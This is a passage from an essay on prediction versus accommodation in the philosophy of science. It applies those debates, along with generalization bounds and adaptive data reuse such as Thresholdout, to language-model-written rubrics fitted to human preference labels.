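### Evidence with no chance of refuting the hypothesis

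Ronald Giere took a more extreme position in 1984, arguing that facts used to construct a hypothesis give it no support because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, offers an analogy for this view. One boy shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bullseye. His brother shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow, so his bullseye doesn't show that he is a good archer.

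Lipton thinks the argument fails because it confuses the theory with the theorist. A theorist who builds a theory to fit known data doesn't risk embarrassment, since he would have proposed something else if the data had been different. But the theory he did propose would still have conflicted with those other data, just as a theory that predicted the data would have.

There are also plain counterexamples. In *Reply to Hudson*, Howson (2007) describes someone who takes all the balls out of an urn, counts $r$ white and $s$ black ones, and concludes that the proportion of white balls is $r/(r+s)$. The hypothesis came from the count, yet the count proves it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out another odd consequence. If a scientist modifies a successful theory to fit one more result, she has designed the new version to fit the old results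 as well, so on Giere's view it has no support. By the same reasoning, if a developer reworded a well-tested rubric to handle one more pair, the earlier tests would not support the new version.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, explains the flaw in Giere's argument. A theorist who builds a hypothesis from the data is certain to get one that fits, whatever the data turn out to be, but it does not follow that this particular hypothesis would have fitted even if it were false. In the urn example, a false proportion could not have matched a correct count. Mayo therefore asks how severe a test the hypothesis has passed. A severe test is one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

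Her standard allows some kinds of accommodation and rules out others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which researchers compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many combinations, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so a hypothesis picked out afterwards had not passed a severe test.

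The consistency filter resembles the nail-biting study much more than the urn, because countless criteria could favour the winner of one labelled pair, while counting every ball in the urn leaves only one possible proportion. As calculated earlier, a developer who makes five attempts per pair could have a 97% chance of finding a useless rubric that passes. Finding a rubric that passes is then hardly a test by Mayo's standard.

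Developers sometimes discard pairs that disagree with their rubrics, and Mayo has examined a similar decision in astronomy. During the solar eclipse of 1919, two expeditions measured whether the Sun bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. Each produced a result in his favour, but one also produced a result against him. The astronomers discarded that result, arguing that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision because she considers the evidence about the mirror a good test of whether the result was reliable, though another philosopher, Robert Hudson, disputes how good that evidence was. OpenRubrics drops pairs that the judge still gets wrong, without comparable evidence that their labels are unreliable. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, but others may reflect preferences that the rubrics failed to capture.

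### The forecaster who got ninety-nine tosses right

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) presents the best-known defence of weak predictivism. In its example, a subject watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, then reports those results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Most people would give her about an even chance of being right. Another subject predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the last. After his first 99 predictions prove correct, most people would be nearly certain that the 100th toss will be heads.

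Both subjects assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. The tosses differ in what they reveal about the subject's method. Let $R$ mean that the method is completely reliable, and suppose that otherwise the subject is guessing. If $p$ is the probability of $R$ beforehand, then after 99 correct predictions Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R \mid \text{99 correct predictions}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{99}}.$$

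Even if $p$ is one in a billion, the odds in favour of a reliable method are now more than $10^{20}$ to 1. But a guesser can read back 99 known results as well as anyone, so doing that leaves the probability of $R$ at $p$. The chance of heads on the last toss is then $p + (1-p)/2$, barely more than a half.

The same calculation works, with smaller numbers, for a procedure that writes criteria. Suppose that one procedure in ten always favours the answer people prefer, and that the rest choose between the two answers at random. A procedure that gets one new label right has an 18% chance of being reliable, and one that gets ten right has a 99% chance. If the procedure already had the ten labels when it wrote the criteria, agreement with them leaves the chance at 10%. Real procedures are neither perfect nor random, so it takes more labelled pairs to tell a fairly good one from a poor one. Maher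 later extended the argument to degrees of reliability.

Maher says that prediction has no advantage in some circumstances. If we already know how reliable a method is, its record of success can't tell us more. His argument also assumes that giving a method the evidence doesn't make it more likely to be reliable. This is reasonable for coins, because past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, but it is much less obvious for rubrics. A writer who reads two answers and learns which one people preferred may learn something about those people's taste and write better criteria as a result. Experiments are needed to find out whether that benefit outweighs the temptation to describe the winner.

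Maher also claimed support from history. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev's table of 62 chemical elements had gaps, and he described three undiscovered elements that should fill them. Chemists were sceptical at first, but after two of the three were discovered, they expected the third. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before the third was found. The number of known elements had hardly changed, so Maher concluded that the successful predictions had changed the chemists' minds about the method of looking for patterns. Douglas and Magnus are less sure, because Mendeleev's table also organised many facts that chemists already had, and it remains unclear whether this or the predictions impressed them more.

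### When everyone can read the theory

Colin Howson and Allan Franklin replied to Maher in 1991. They accepted his verdict on the coin and derived it more simply, but denied that Mendeleev's case was similar. As Howson restates the argument, the coin case involves only the bare hypothesis that the subject is reliable, and what this implies about the first 99 tosses depends on whether the subject was told the results. The periodic law, however, is an explicit theory with the same consequences regardless of who knew what and when. If those consequences would be improbable without the theory, they support it whether they were observed before or after it was proposed. Maher rejected the criticism in *Howson and Franklin on Prediction* (1993), though he allowed that opponents of predictivism might have dimly grasped "a grain of truth".

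Anyone can read a rubric, just as anyone can read the periodic law. A developer can see that "mentions ripples in a pond" is a poor standard without knowing anything about its writer. But a criterion such as "is concise" could be excellent or irrelevant, and the text alone may not show which. The judge's own opinions also affect the verdict. The writer's record therefore matters more when a developer can tell less from the text.

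Howson adds that if enough computers print different sequences of heads and tails, one is certain to match the 99 tosses, even though none can forecast a coin. The match is no reason to trust that computer on the next toss. Kawabata and Sugawara's search, which tried up to 96 rubrics per pair, was likewise almost certain to find one that favoured the labelled winner, even though the rubric writer did not see the label.

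In 2001, Marc Lange explained the coin example differently. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate, starting with tails. The subject who watched them and the subject who predicted them now seem about equally credible when they both say that the 100th toss will be heads. Lange concludes that the difference in Maher's example arises because the sequence looks random. Philosophers call such a sequence an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which evidence for one gives no support to the others. Someone who predicts it correctly gives us reason to think that something ties it together after all, whereas we can see the pattern in an alternating sequence for ourselves.

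Lange thinks accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions, which join unrelated claims, and a list of criteria can easily be an arbitrary conjunction. For example, "explains that air scatters blue light more", "is under 80 words" and "uses an everyday comparison" might all favour answer A. When A wins, the whole rubric gets credit, even though evidence that people care about the physics isn't evidence that they care about the word limit.

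### Was the label needed?

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that Maher's account is at best a less well formulated version of his own, and that Lange's suggestion fails. On Worrall's account, a theory has a core claim and often some free parameters, whose values the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate the wavelength from the pattern of light and dark bands that the lamp produces behind two slits. The pattern then supports the version of the wave theory with that wavelength, but only if we already have reason to believe that light is a wave. It gives no support to the core claim by itself.

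Howson gives the mathematics for a similar case. Let $h$ be a hypothesis that predicts evidence $e$ outright, and let $h(x)$ be a rival with a free parameter. The evidence fixes the parameter at $a$, which produces the specific hypothesis $h(a)$. If $e$ was equally probable with and without $h(x)$, then

$$P(h(a) \mid e) = P(h(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h(a) \mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(h(x))} \cdot \frac{1}{P(e)}.$$

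So the adjusted hypothesis ends up exactly as probable as the unadjusted one was at the start. If the two rivals start out equally probable, the one that predicted the evidence ends up more probable, and the difference is larger the more surprising the evidence was.

In the sky example, suppose we begin by giving a 10% probability to the hypothesis that people chose the more accurate answer. We give another 10% to the hypothesis that length decided the matter, split evenly between "shorter wins" and "longer wins". Before we see the label, A and B are equally likely to be the winner. The label then has these effects:

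| Hypothesis | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| The more accurate answer wins | 10% | 20% |
| Length decides | 10% | 10% |
| – the shorter answer wins | 5% | 10% |
| – the longer answer wins | 5% | 0% |

"The shorter answer wins" doubles in probability, so a label does support a criterion that someone wrote to fit it. But we have learned nothing about whether length mattered. A writer who has seen the label and proposes "is under 80 words" has assumed that people care about length and used the label only to decide which direction they prefer. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If we already had good reason to think that these people judge by length, "the shorter answer wins" could end up more probable than a criterion based on accuracy. Howson thinks this is correct, which brings him close to Keynes.

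Worrall argues that it matters whether the theorist needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, not whether he used it. A writer who has seen the label might propose the scattering criterion because A meets it, but anyone with a physics textbook could have reached it without the label. The label can therefore count as something that criterion predicts.

Barnes focuses on why someone endorses a theory rather than how they built it. For him, evidence is novel if the person endorses the theory with enough confidence on other grounds. This suits rubrics well, because a developer can ask a model to defend each criterion without mentioning the label, even though nobody may be able to reconstruct how the model generated it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes argues that a confident prediction reveals that the predictor has background beliefs that support the theory, and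 that success is evidence for those beliefs. If a rubric writer who hasn't seen the label expects people to prefer the answer with the correct physics, and they do, that supports a belief the writer can use for other prompts.

### Fudging and reliable aim

After rejecting the bullseye argument, Lipton gives two reasons for preferring predictions. Scientists can choose which predictions to check, and they have a motive to choose ones that would strongly support their hypothesis, whereas they have to take existing data as they find them. In the sky rubric example, the label on A and B cannot distinguish physics from brevity, but a developer looking for a new test can choose to compare A with C, which is short and wrong.

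The other reason is the temptation to fudge. A good theory should be simple and should also fit varied evidence, and these aims conflict. A theorist who knows the data may add a complication to fit an awkward result, perhaps without noticing. Phlogiston theory, for example, held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight in burning, some of the theory's supporters suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. A theorist who doesn't know the result has no reason to add such a patch, and wouldn't know which one to add. Lipton compares this to a medical trial in which the doctor's judgement is more reliable because he doesn't know which patients received the drug, and so doesn't know what the "right" answer is supposed to be.

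The ban on unrequested headings in CDRRM's rubric for the marketing summary may be a patch of this kind. A careful reader can catch some fudges by inspection, but Lipton's argument requires only that people sometimes miss them, not that every accommodated theory contains one. If people do miss some, knowing that a rubric's writer had the label is a reason to inspect the rubric more closely.

Roger White (2003) compares the theorist to an archer. Her theory may fit the data because she designed it to fit, or because her way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth. If she did not design it to fit, the fit is evidence of good aim. If she did, the design already explains the fit, and we learn nothing about her aim.

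This is close to Maher's argument, but White draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks prediction would keep some of its value even for someone with all the evidence and background knowledge available to scientists at the time. That person still would not know exactly how reliable the standards for weighing evidence are, and successful predictions are evidence about that. His point seems especially relevant to language models, since developers can read an entire rubric and still not know how reliably the model that wrote it chooses criteria.

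### Old evidence and tuned climate models

Evidence that everybody already has causes a separate problem for Bayesians. On their account, evidence $e$ supports hypothesis $h$ if $P(h \mid e) > P(h)$. But if we are already certain of $e$, then $P(e) = 1$ and

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h \text{ and } e)}{P(e)} = P(h).$$

Known evidence could then never support anything, so Einstein's theory would have gained nothing from explaining Mercury's orbit. This problem of old evidence affects prediction as well as accommodation in this setting. Howson proposed in 1984 that we calculate with the probabilities we would have had without knowing $e$. He later lost faith in subjective Bayesianism, which treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, and *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) quotes him as calling the problem "actually intractable" for that view.

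The figures in the table above make sense only if the starting probabilities leave the label out, which can be a problem for rubrics in practice. Suppose a language model has learned from thousands of labelled pairs that people like short answers. If a developer uses the model's confidence in that preference as the starting probability and then updates it on the same pairs, the developer counts those labels twice.

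Climate models contain quantities that nobody can measure well, such as the effect of airborne particles on the Earth's energy balance. Scientists often tune these quantities until the model reproduces past observations, and many hold that the same observations cannot also raise confidence in the model. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, call this the view that double-counting is bad, and argue that Bayesians should reject it.

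They start with the simplest kind of model, a straight line with random error:

$$y(t) = \alpha t + \beta + N(0, \sigma).$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, there are 16 possible lines. Tuning the model means finding which lines make the observed data most probable. Data support one line over another when that line makes them more probable, so a single use of the data both tunes the model and shows which lines the data support. Steele and Werndl also argue that the same data can support one whole family of models over another, which Worrall's later work suggests would be illegitimate.

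Suppose a rubric is based on ten labelled pairs of answers, and we compare two families of rules, one about length ("shorter wins" or "longer wins") and one about accuracy ("more accurate wins" or "less accurate wins"). Within each family, both rules start out equally likely, and every rule has a 10% error rate. If the shorter answer won five times and the more accurate answer won nine times, either length rule agrees with only five labels, so choosing between them after seeing the labels doesn't improve the fit. Averaged over the two rules in each family, the labels are about 3,300 times as probable under the accuracy family as under the length family. The same ten labels therefore both pick the direction of the accuracy rule and favour accuracy over length.

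The single sky pair, by contrast, gave no evidence about whether length mattered, because one of the two length rules was bound to fit it perfectly. The calculation also depends on small families that we listed in advance. A model that writes criteria freely has no such list, and nobody averages over all the criteria it might have written. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober base their version of weak predictivism on the resulting danger of overfitting, which is the subject of the next section.

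Steele and Werndl accept that old data have limits as evidence. The data can favor one model over a rival even when both are improbable, and past observations may be a poor guide to a future climate. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they also allow that some statistical methods fit part of the intuition against double-counting. One is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the data, tunes the model on the rest and tests it on what was set aside. Mathias Frisch defended predictivism in 2015. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the assessment of climate models displays the weak form. That is compatible with much of what Steele and Werndl argue, since data used to tune a model can still be evidence for it, even if they count for less.

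### Which positions condemn label-aware criteria?

Giere's is the only one of these positions on which a pair's label gives no support at all to a rubric written to fit it. The counterexamples to that view are convincing, and even on his argument, labels from other pairs could support the rubric. A strong predictivist would discount the original label, though not to zero, however much we learned about the rubric. Keynes and Howson would not discount the label merely because the rubric was written to fit it.

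For weak predictivists, the answer depends on how the writer arrived at the criteria, and it can differ within a single rubric. In OpenRubrics, the hard rules come from the prompt and can be found without the label, so on Worrall's account the label can count as ordinary evidence for them. The principles need more scrutiny, because the writer knew from the label which differences to praise.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between prediction and accommodation deserves so much attention. In *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Syrjänen (2022) accepts that fudging and overfitting are real problems but argues that predictions have problems of their own, and that fitting more data can often make up for the disadvantage of accommodation. He would rather assess a theory's consequences, including how specific they are and how wide a range of cases they cover. By that standard,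 "mentions ripples in a pond" is a weak criterion whoever wrote it, because it barely helps to compare other answers.

Dellsén finds an advantage in accommodation, because scientists who had their data before they had a hypothesis cannot have invented or adjusted the data to suit it. He regards this as compatible with weak predictivism, since prediction and accommodation can reveal different things. Fraud is probably a minor concern with preference labels, but unintended influence matters. Mahmoud and colleagues' evaluators preferred different models depending on whether they used the rubrics. A new label from someone who has read the rubric is therefore a poor test of it, even though the label is new in every sense that predictivists discuss. A label made before the rubric was written at least can't have been influenced by it.

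The comparison with science is limited when a rubric is used as a reward, because the policy changes its answers in response to the rubric, while a theory of Mercury's orbit does not change the orbit. A procedure's record of predicting labels, which Maher's argument relies on, is therefore a much weaker reason for trust after training.

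## How closely can a rubric fit known pairs without learning what people prefer?

A set of rubrics can agree with every label in a collection and still be useless on new pairs. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that the hypothesis matches accidents in the data as well as the pattern behind them. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) treats overfitting as the key to the dispute over whether prediction is better than accommodation, which is fitting a hypothesis to known data. It suggests that accommodation is defective only when people fail to guard against overfitting. On this view, the rubric writer's freedom to fit the labels is what matters, and a developer can sometimes measure it.

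### Penny, Annie and the price of a parameter

In their example, two scientists end up with the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing only part of the data, then accurately predicts the rest. Annie proposes hers after seeing all the data. Should we expect Penny's theory to do better on future data?

Suppose the data are eight points on a graph, each with some measurement error. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and will miss most of the points by a little. A seventh-degree polynomial has eight and can pass through every point, but only by fitting the errors too, so it will probably predict new points badly. A perfect fit to noisy data is a sign of overfitting, because even the true curve would miss some of the points.

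Preference labels are also noisy. If people choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time, a rubric that always favours accuracy will disagree with about a fifth of the labels. A rubric that agrees with every label must have fitted the exceptions too. Liu and colleagues' consistency filter in *CDRRM* keeps only rubrics that agree with the labels.

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this. Let $M$ be a family of curves with $k$ adjustable parameters, and let $L(M)$ be the member that fits the data best. Then

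$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the family will predict new data. Each parameter costs one unit of log-likelihood, so adding one is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

Annie's theory can be as good as Penny's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober hold that it makes no difference who predicted what if they propose the same theory, or if we can compute both theories' Akaike scores and compare them. Annie's theory may even be better, since she has more data for estimating its parameters. Penny's success matters when we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them. An overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part of the data, so Penny's success suggests that she didn't overfit the first part. Annie's good fit could have come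 from a sound theory or from overfitting. How much less we should trust her theory depends on how often people in her position overfit, which is an empirical question.

Developers can't easily count the parameters of a rubric, even though they can read it. The criterion "Is under 80 words" contains one number, but counting parameters ignores the writer's choice to look at length instead of tone, spelling or the number of examples. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) defend an alternative, minimum message length, which scores a hypothesis by the length of the shortest message that states the hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data. They argue that Akaike's score can be undefined and performs worse on small samples. Message length also suits rubrics better, because a rubric is already a piece of text.

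### Counting the rubrics that someone could have written

Suppose a developer chooses a judge and a code for writing rubrics as strings of zeros and ones, and does both before looking at any labels. There are at most $2^b$ rubrics that take $b$ bits. For a rubric of that length, tested on $n$ independent pairs, the following holds with probability at least $1-d$:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

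The observed error is the share of the $n$ pairs on which the judge, using the rubric, fails to pick the preferred answer. The true error is the share it would get wrong in an unlimited supply of new pairs from the same source. The number $d$ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the sample was unlucky, and $\ln 2$ converts bits into natural-log units.

The proof starts with one rubric chosen in advance. The chance that its observed error is more than $\varepsilon$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $2^b$ rubrics, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $2^b e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that equal to $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root above. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same textbook theorem, with the logarithm of the number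 of hypotheses in place of $b \ln 2$.

The guarantee applies to all $2^b$ rubrics at once, so it also covers rubrics chosen after seeing the data. It still holds if a writer reads every pair and label, tries thousands of rubrics, keeps the one that fits best and revises it repeatedly on the same pairs, as long as the final version fits in $b$ bits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same counting to analyses with several steps. If $k$ bits describe the earlier results, those results can influence the next step in at most $2^k$ ways.

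With 2,000 pairs and $d = 0.05$, the margin to add to the observed error is as follows:

| Bits in the rubric | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (a single rubric, fixed before seeing the labels) | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.59 |

With 2,000 known pairs, a 100-bit rubric that gets 20% of them wrong has an error of at most about 33% on new pairs. If a 2,000-bit rubric gets every known pair right, the formula guarantees only that its error on new pairs is below 59%, while a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. At eight bits per character, 2,000 bits is 250 characters, or about 40 words of English. Such a rubric may still be excellent, since the formula allows for the most misleading rubric anyone could have chosen, but its agreement with the 2,000 labels isn't enough to establish that.

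Some methods use far fewer labels. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) revises one rubric per task using 36 security reports, 46 summaries or 48 other responses, each labelled only as a pass or a fail. Even with 48 labels, the margin for a 100-bit rubric is 0.87. Evidence for rubrics learned from so few examples therefore has to come from how they perform on other outputs.

### A new rubric for every pair, or one for thousands

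For a rubric written for a single pair, $n$ is 1 and the margin is above 1 even if $b$ is 0, so the bound gives no information. The label carries at most one bit, enough to indicate one of two answers, so a writer who can produce a rubric for either answer can match the label.

A developer might reply that 2,000 such rubrics, each of which agrees with its own label, amount to a test on 2,000 pairs. But the whole set then counts as the hypothesis. Even if each rubric contributes only one free bit, the set has 2,000 bits and the margin is 0.59. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the set grows with the data. When $b = n$, the margin never falls below

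$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}} \approx 0.59.$$

A plain list of the 2,000 labels would fit equally well, and it would be no help with pair 2,001.

Actual rubric writers have about this much freedom. For nearly every pair, Kawabata and Sugawara's search found rubrics favouring each of the two answers, so it could have matched almost all the labels even if they had been random.

Akinwande and colleagues ran almost the opposite test, on text that many examples share. Their classifier compares a photo with a short phrase for each class, and a search picks the words in those phrases, one token at a time, to maximise accuracy on labelled photos. When they randomly changed some of the training labels, accuracy fell on both the training and test photos. A few words per class could not fit the wrong labels, so it is informative when such phrases do fit a set of labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten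 classes, a tighter version of the bound guaranteed an error below 6.3%, and the actual test error was 2.8%.

A writer who produces a new rubric for each pair can ask for brevity where the short answer won and for thorough detail where the long one did. A single rubric for all the pairs has to favour one or the other, so it gets some pairs wrong. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *PReMISE*. For each of four collections of human preferences, they took 1,000 pairs and had a model list 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers in each pair differed. They then merged similar criteria and selected 20, favouring those that came up often. Judges using these rubrics picked the preferred answer in 65.0% of 3,000 other pairs. Roy and colleagues point out that length or brevity can distinguish the answers in many pairs and still favour the preferred one only about half the time.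 When they kept only criteria that usually favoured the preferred answer in the original 1,000 pairs, accuracy on the other pairs rose to 68.6%.

These results come from fresh pairs, so the margin of error no longer depends on the rubric's length. For one fixed rubric and judge, it is about 0.02 with 3,000 new pairs. The results also show that a shared rubric can avoid overfitting and still miss much of what people care about. With the smallest of the three judges, the improved rubrics did worse than no rubric.

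A developer without pairs to spare could instead limit the writer's freedom by fixing a menu of criteria in advance and using the labelled pairs only to decide which ones to keep. For example, a menu of 40 criteria allows 40 yes-or-no choices, or 40 bits, however long the criteria are. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is 0.12. Roy and colleagues also chose from about 40 criteria at one stage, but those criteria came from the same 1,000 pairs, so this calculation doesn't apply.

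*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) explicitly aims to compress a set of preferences into a short list of principles. A model proposes principles that might explain the preferences, and the method groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The final list contains the principles that best help a model reconstruct the original labels. Success is measured by agreement with those same labels. That agreement is real evidence when a few sentences have to account for many labels, though it would be almost meaningless if each pair had its own rubric.

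The generator that Liu and colleagues train on the OpenRubrics data is a shared hypothesis, because it has to work for every prompt. But its weights take billions of bits to write down, so the bound doesn't help, and only testing it on new prompts can show whether it has learned what people prefer.

### Language models do not write arbitrary rubrics

The calculation so far treats all rubrics of the same length alike. But a language model is far more likely to propose "is accurate" than "has an even number of commas", and it seems unfair to penalize it for absurd rubrics it would never write.

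The bound can take this into account. Let $P(r)$ be the probability that a language model assigns to rubric $r$ before it has any information about the labels. We can then choose a code that gives probable rubrics short descriptions, and set

$$b = -\log_2 P(r).$$

A rubric with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits long, however many characters it has. The guarantee still holds, because the probabilities of all the rubrics add up to no more than 1. Akinwande and colleagues obtained their tighter bound in essentially this way.

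In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a one-sentence instruction that would help a model recognise hate speech, using between about 150 and 300 labelled comments. If their log-likelihoods are natural logarithms, encoding "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes about 57 bits when the language model has no context, and 39 when it is first given a description of the task. "Is this hate speech?" takes 25 bits with that description. A long instruction that mentions race, religion, sexual orientation and an intent to cause harm takes 120.

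The long instruction, which came from a search for accuracy alone, had the lowest error on the comments used in the search, 8.7%, but its error on new comments was 14.1%. The 25-bit question had an error of 13.1% on the search comments and 11.2% on new ones. Overfitting would produce this pattern, although the confidence intervals for the errors on new comments overlap. The best guaranteed upper limit on error was also loose, at 47% for an instruction whose measured error was 11%.

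So the objection is a good one, and prior knowledge can make a sensible criterion cheap enough to learn from a few hundred labels. But a low cost means only that the model expected the criterion. In the sky example, imagine two rubric writers. One has learned from people who reward accuracy, and the other from people who usually pick the shorter answer. The table gives invented costs in bits:

| Criterion | Writer who expects accuracy | Writer who expects brevity |
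|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more | 4 | 10 |
| Is under 80 words | 10 | 4 |
| Mentions ripples in a pond | 20 | 20 |

All three criteria fit the label that prefers A to B, so each writer chooses the one that seems most natural. Both sensibly reject the criterion about the pond, but the first writer chooses physics and the second chooses brevity, and we can't tell from the label which is right. If the people who preferred A care about accuracy, the second writer's prior knowledge has made the wrong criterion look natural. A language model's probabilities have a similar weakness, because they partly reflect how common a phrase is, and "is concise" would sound natural in almost any rubric.

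More pairs can correct a bad prior if they all test the same rubric. Suppose people prefer a long, correct answer to the short answer that compares the sky to a blueberry's skin. If either criterion would get 10% of labels wrong, this label is nine times as probable under the scattering criterion as under the word limit, which gives $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits of evidence for the scattering criterion. Two such labels outweigh the six-bit advantage that the second writer's prior gave brevity. But if that writer produces a new rubric for every pair, it can reward accuracy on these two pairs and brevity on the next, because the evidence from one pair doesn't constrain the rubric for another.

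The prior also has to be independent of the labels. Akinwande and colleagues warn that their guarantees may fail if the image model they used had already trained on the same photos. The same problem arises if a rubric writer or judge has trained on the preference pairs, because the model's weights then contain some of the information in the labels, and a count of the rubric's bits doesn't include it.

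*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives a real example of a criterion that one comparison supports and a second counts against. The answer to a multiple-choice question is 29, the only option not divisible by 3, and a proposed criterion requires two separate reasoning steps. Editing one response to violate the criterion removes its whole justification, so the original version wins and the criterion looks useful. Another response justifies the choice in one step. Splitting that step in two makes the response no better, so the method rejects the criterion. In the first comparison, the version with two steps was also the only one that gave any reason at all, much as the briefer of A and B is also the one that gets the physics right.

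## What happens when the same preference data are used repeatedly to revise criteria?

A fresh set of labelled pairs gives an unbiased estimate of a rubric's accuracy, however long the rubric is. But few developers stop after one test. They look at the score, change a criterion and test again, usually on the same pairs because new labels cost money. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because earlier results on the data influence which hypothesis is tested on it next. After enough rounds, the pairs no longer count as held-out data, even if nobody revising the criteria has read them.

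### What a score reveals about the labels

Suppose a developer tests rubrics on 2,000 labelled pairs but sees only each rubric's overall accuracy. Two rubrics give the same verdict on every pair but one. If one rubric gets 1,401 pairs right and the other gets 1,400, the developer can infer the label of the pair on which they differ. By repeating this, the developer could work out all 2,000 labels and write a rubric that agrees with them all.

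Nobody does this by accident, but ordinary revision is a less efficient version of it. A developer who keeps a new criterion because accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.4% is responding to a net change of eight pairs, which may be due to chance.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this problem. In its setup, an analyst has $n$ random examples and asks $k$ questions, each about the average of some quantity over the whole population, such as a rubric's accuracy on all possible pairs. The goal is to bound the largest error among the $k$ answers.

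If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the error grows like

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}},$$

up to a constant. This is very slow: squaring the number of questions makes the error only 1.4 times as large. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst gets exact averages over the examples, the error can grow like

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

When questions depend on earlier answers, asking a hundred times as many can make the error ten times as large. One final question that draws on all the earlier answers is enough to cause this, even without a long chain of revisions.

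*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to produce such an error, called the boosting attack. Applied to rubrics, it would start with $k$ criteria unrelated to quality, each of which favours a random answer in every pair. The developer scores each criterion separately, keeps those that agree with at least half the labels, and combines them by majority vote. By luck, the kept criteria agree with slightly more than half the labels on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 320 criteria and 2,000 pairs, the combined rubric would score about 59% on those pairs and 50% on any others.

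Dwork and colleagues found that adding random noise to the answers slows the growth. If every reported accuracy is off by a random point or so, a difference of one pair between two rubrics tells the developer almost nothing. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, which limits how much any single example can affect the probability of any result. With noise, the error grows like

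$$\frac{k^{1/5}(\log k)^{3/5}}{n^{2/5}},$$

so a hundred times as many questions multiply it by about 2.5, leaving aside the logarithm.

### An accuracy of 63% on random data

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with synthetic data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. The attributes contain no information about the labels, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%.

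The imaginary analyst measures how each attribute correlates with the label in the training and holdout sets. An attribute is kept only if the two correlations have the same sign and both are at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then takes the $k$ remaining attributes with the largest training correlations and builds a classifier in which each gets one vote. With $k = 500$, the classifier's accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

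Even when every attribute has to pass a check on data outside the training set, about 5% of useless attributes will pass by luck, which is roughly 500 out of 10,000. Their correlation with the holdout labels averages only about 0.015. That is negligible for one attribute, but the combined vote of all 500 is right 63% of the time on the holdout set. On new data the correlations disappear and accuracy falls back to 50%.

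A developer makes the same mistake by testing criteria one at a time on a set of pairs, keeping those that help, and reporting the finished rubric's accuracy on those pairs. Cross-validation would not fix this if the developer used the same data to choose the criteria and evaluate the result.

### Revealing less of each result

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst may do anything with the training set. For each question about the holdout set, such as a rubric's accuracy, the algorithm works as follows:

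1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold $T$, to which it has added some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus random noise, draws new noise for the threshold, and subtracts one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a rubric gets 80% of the training pairs and 79% of the holdout pairs right, the algorithm returns 80%. The developer could have computed that figure from the training pairs, so the only new information is that the two scores are close. If a rubric scores 88% in training and 78% on the holdout set, the algorithm returns a figure near 78% and reduces the budget by one. It therefore reveals a holdout score only when it detects overfitting. For a fixed budget, the number of examples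 needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions, much as it does for questions fixed in advance.

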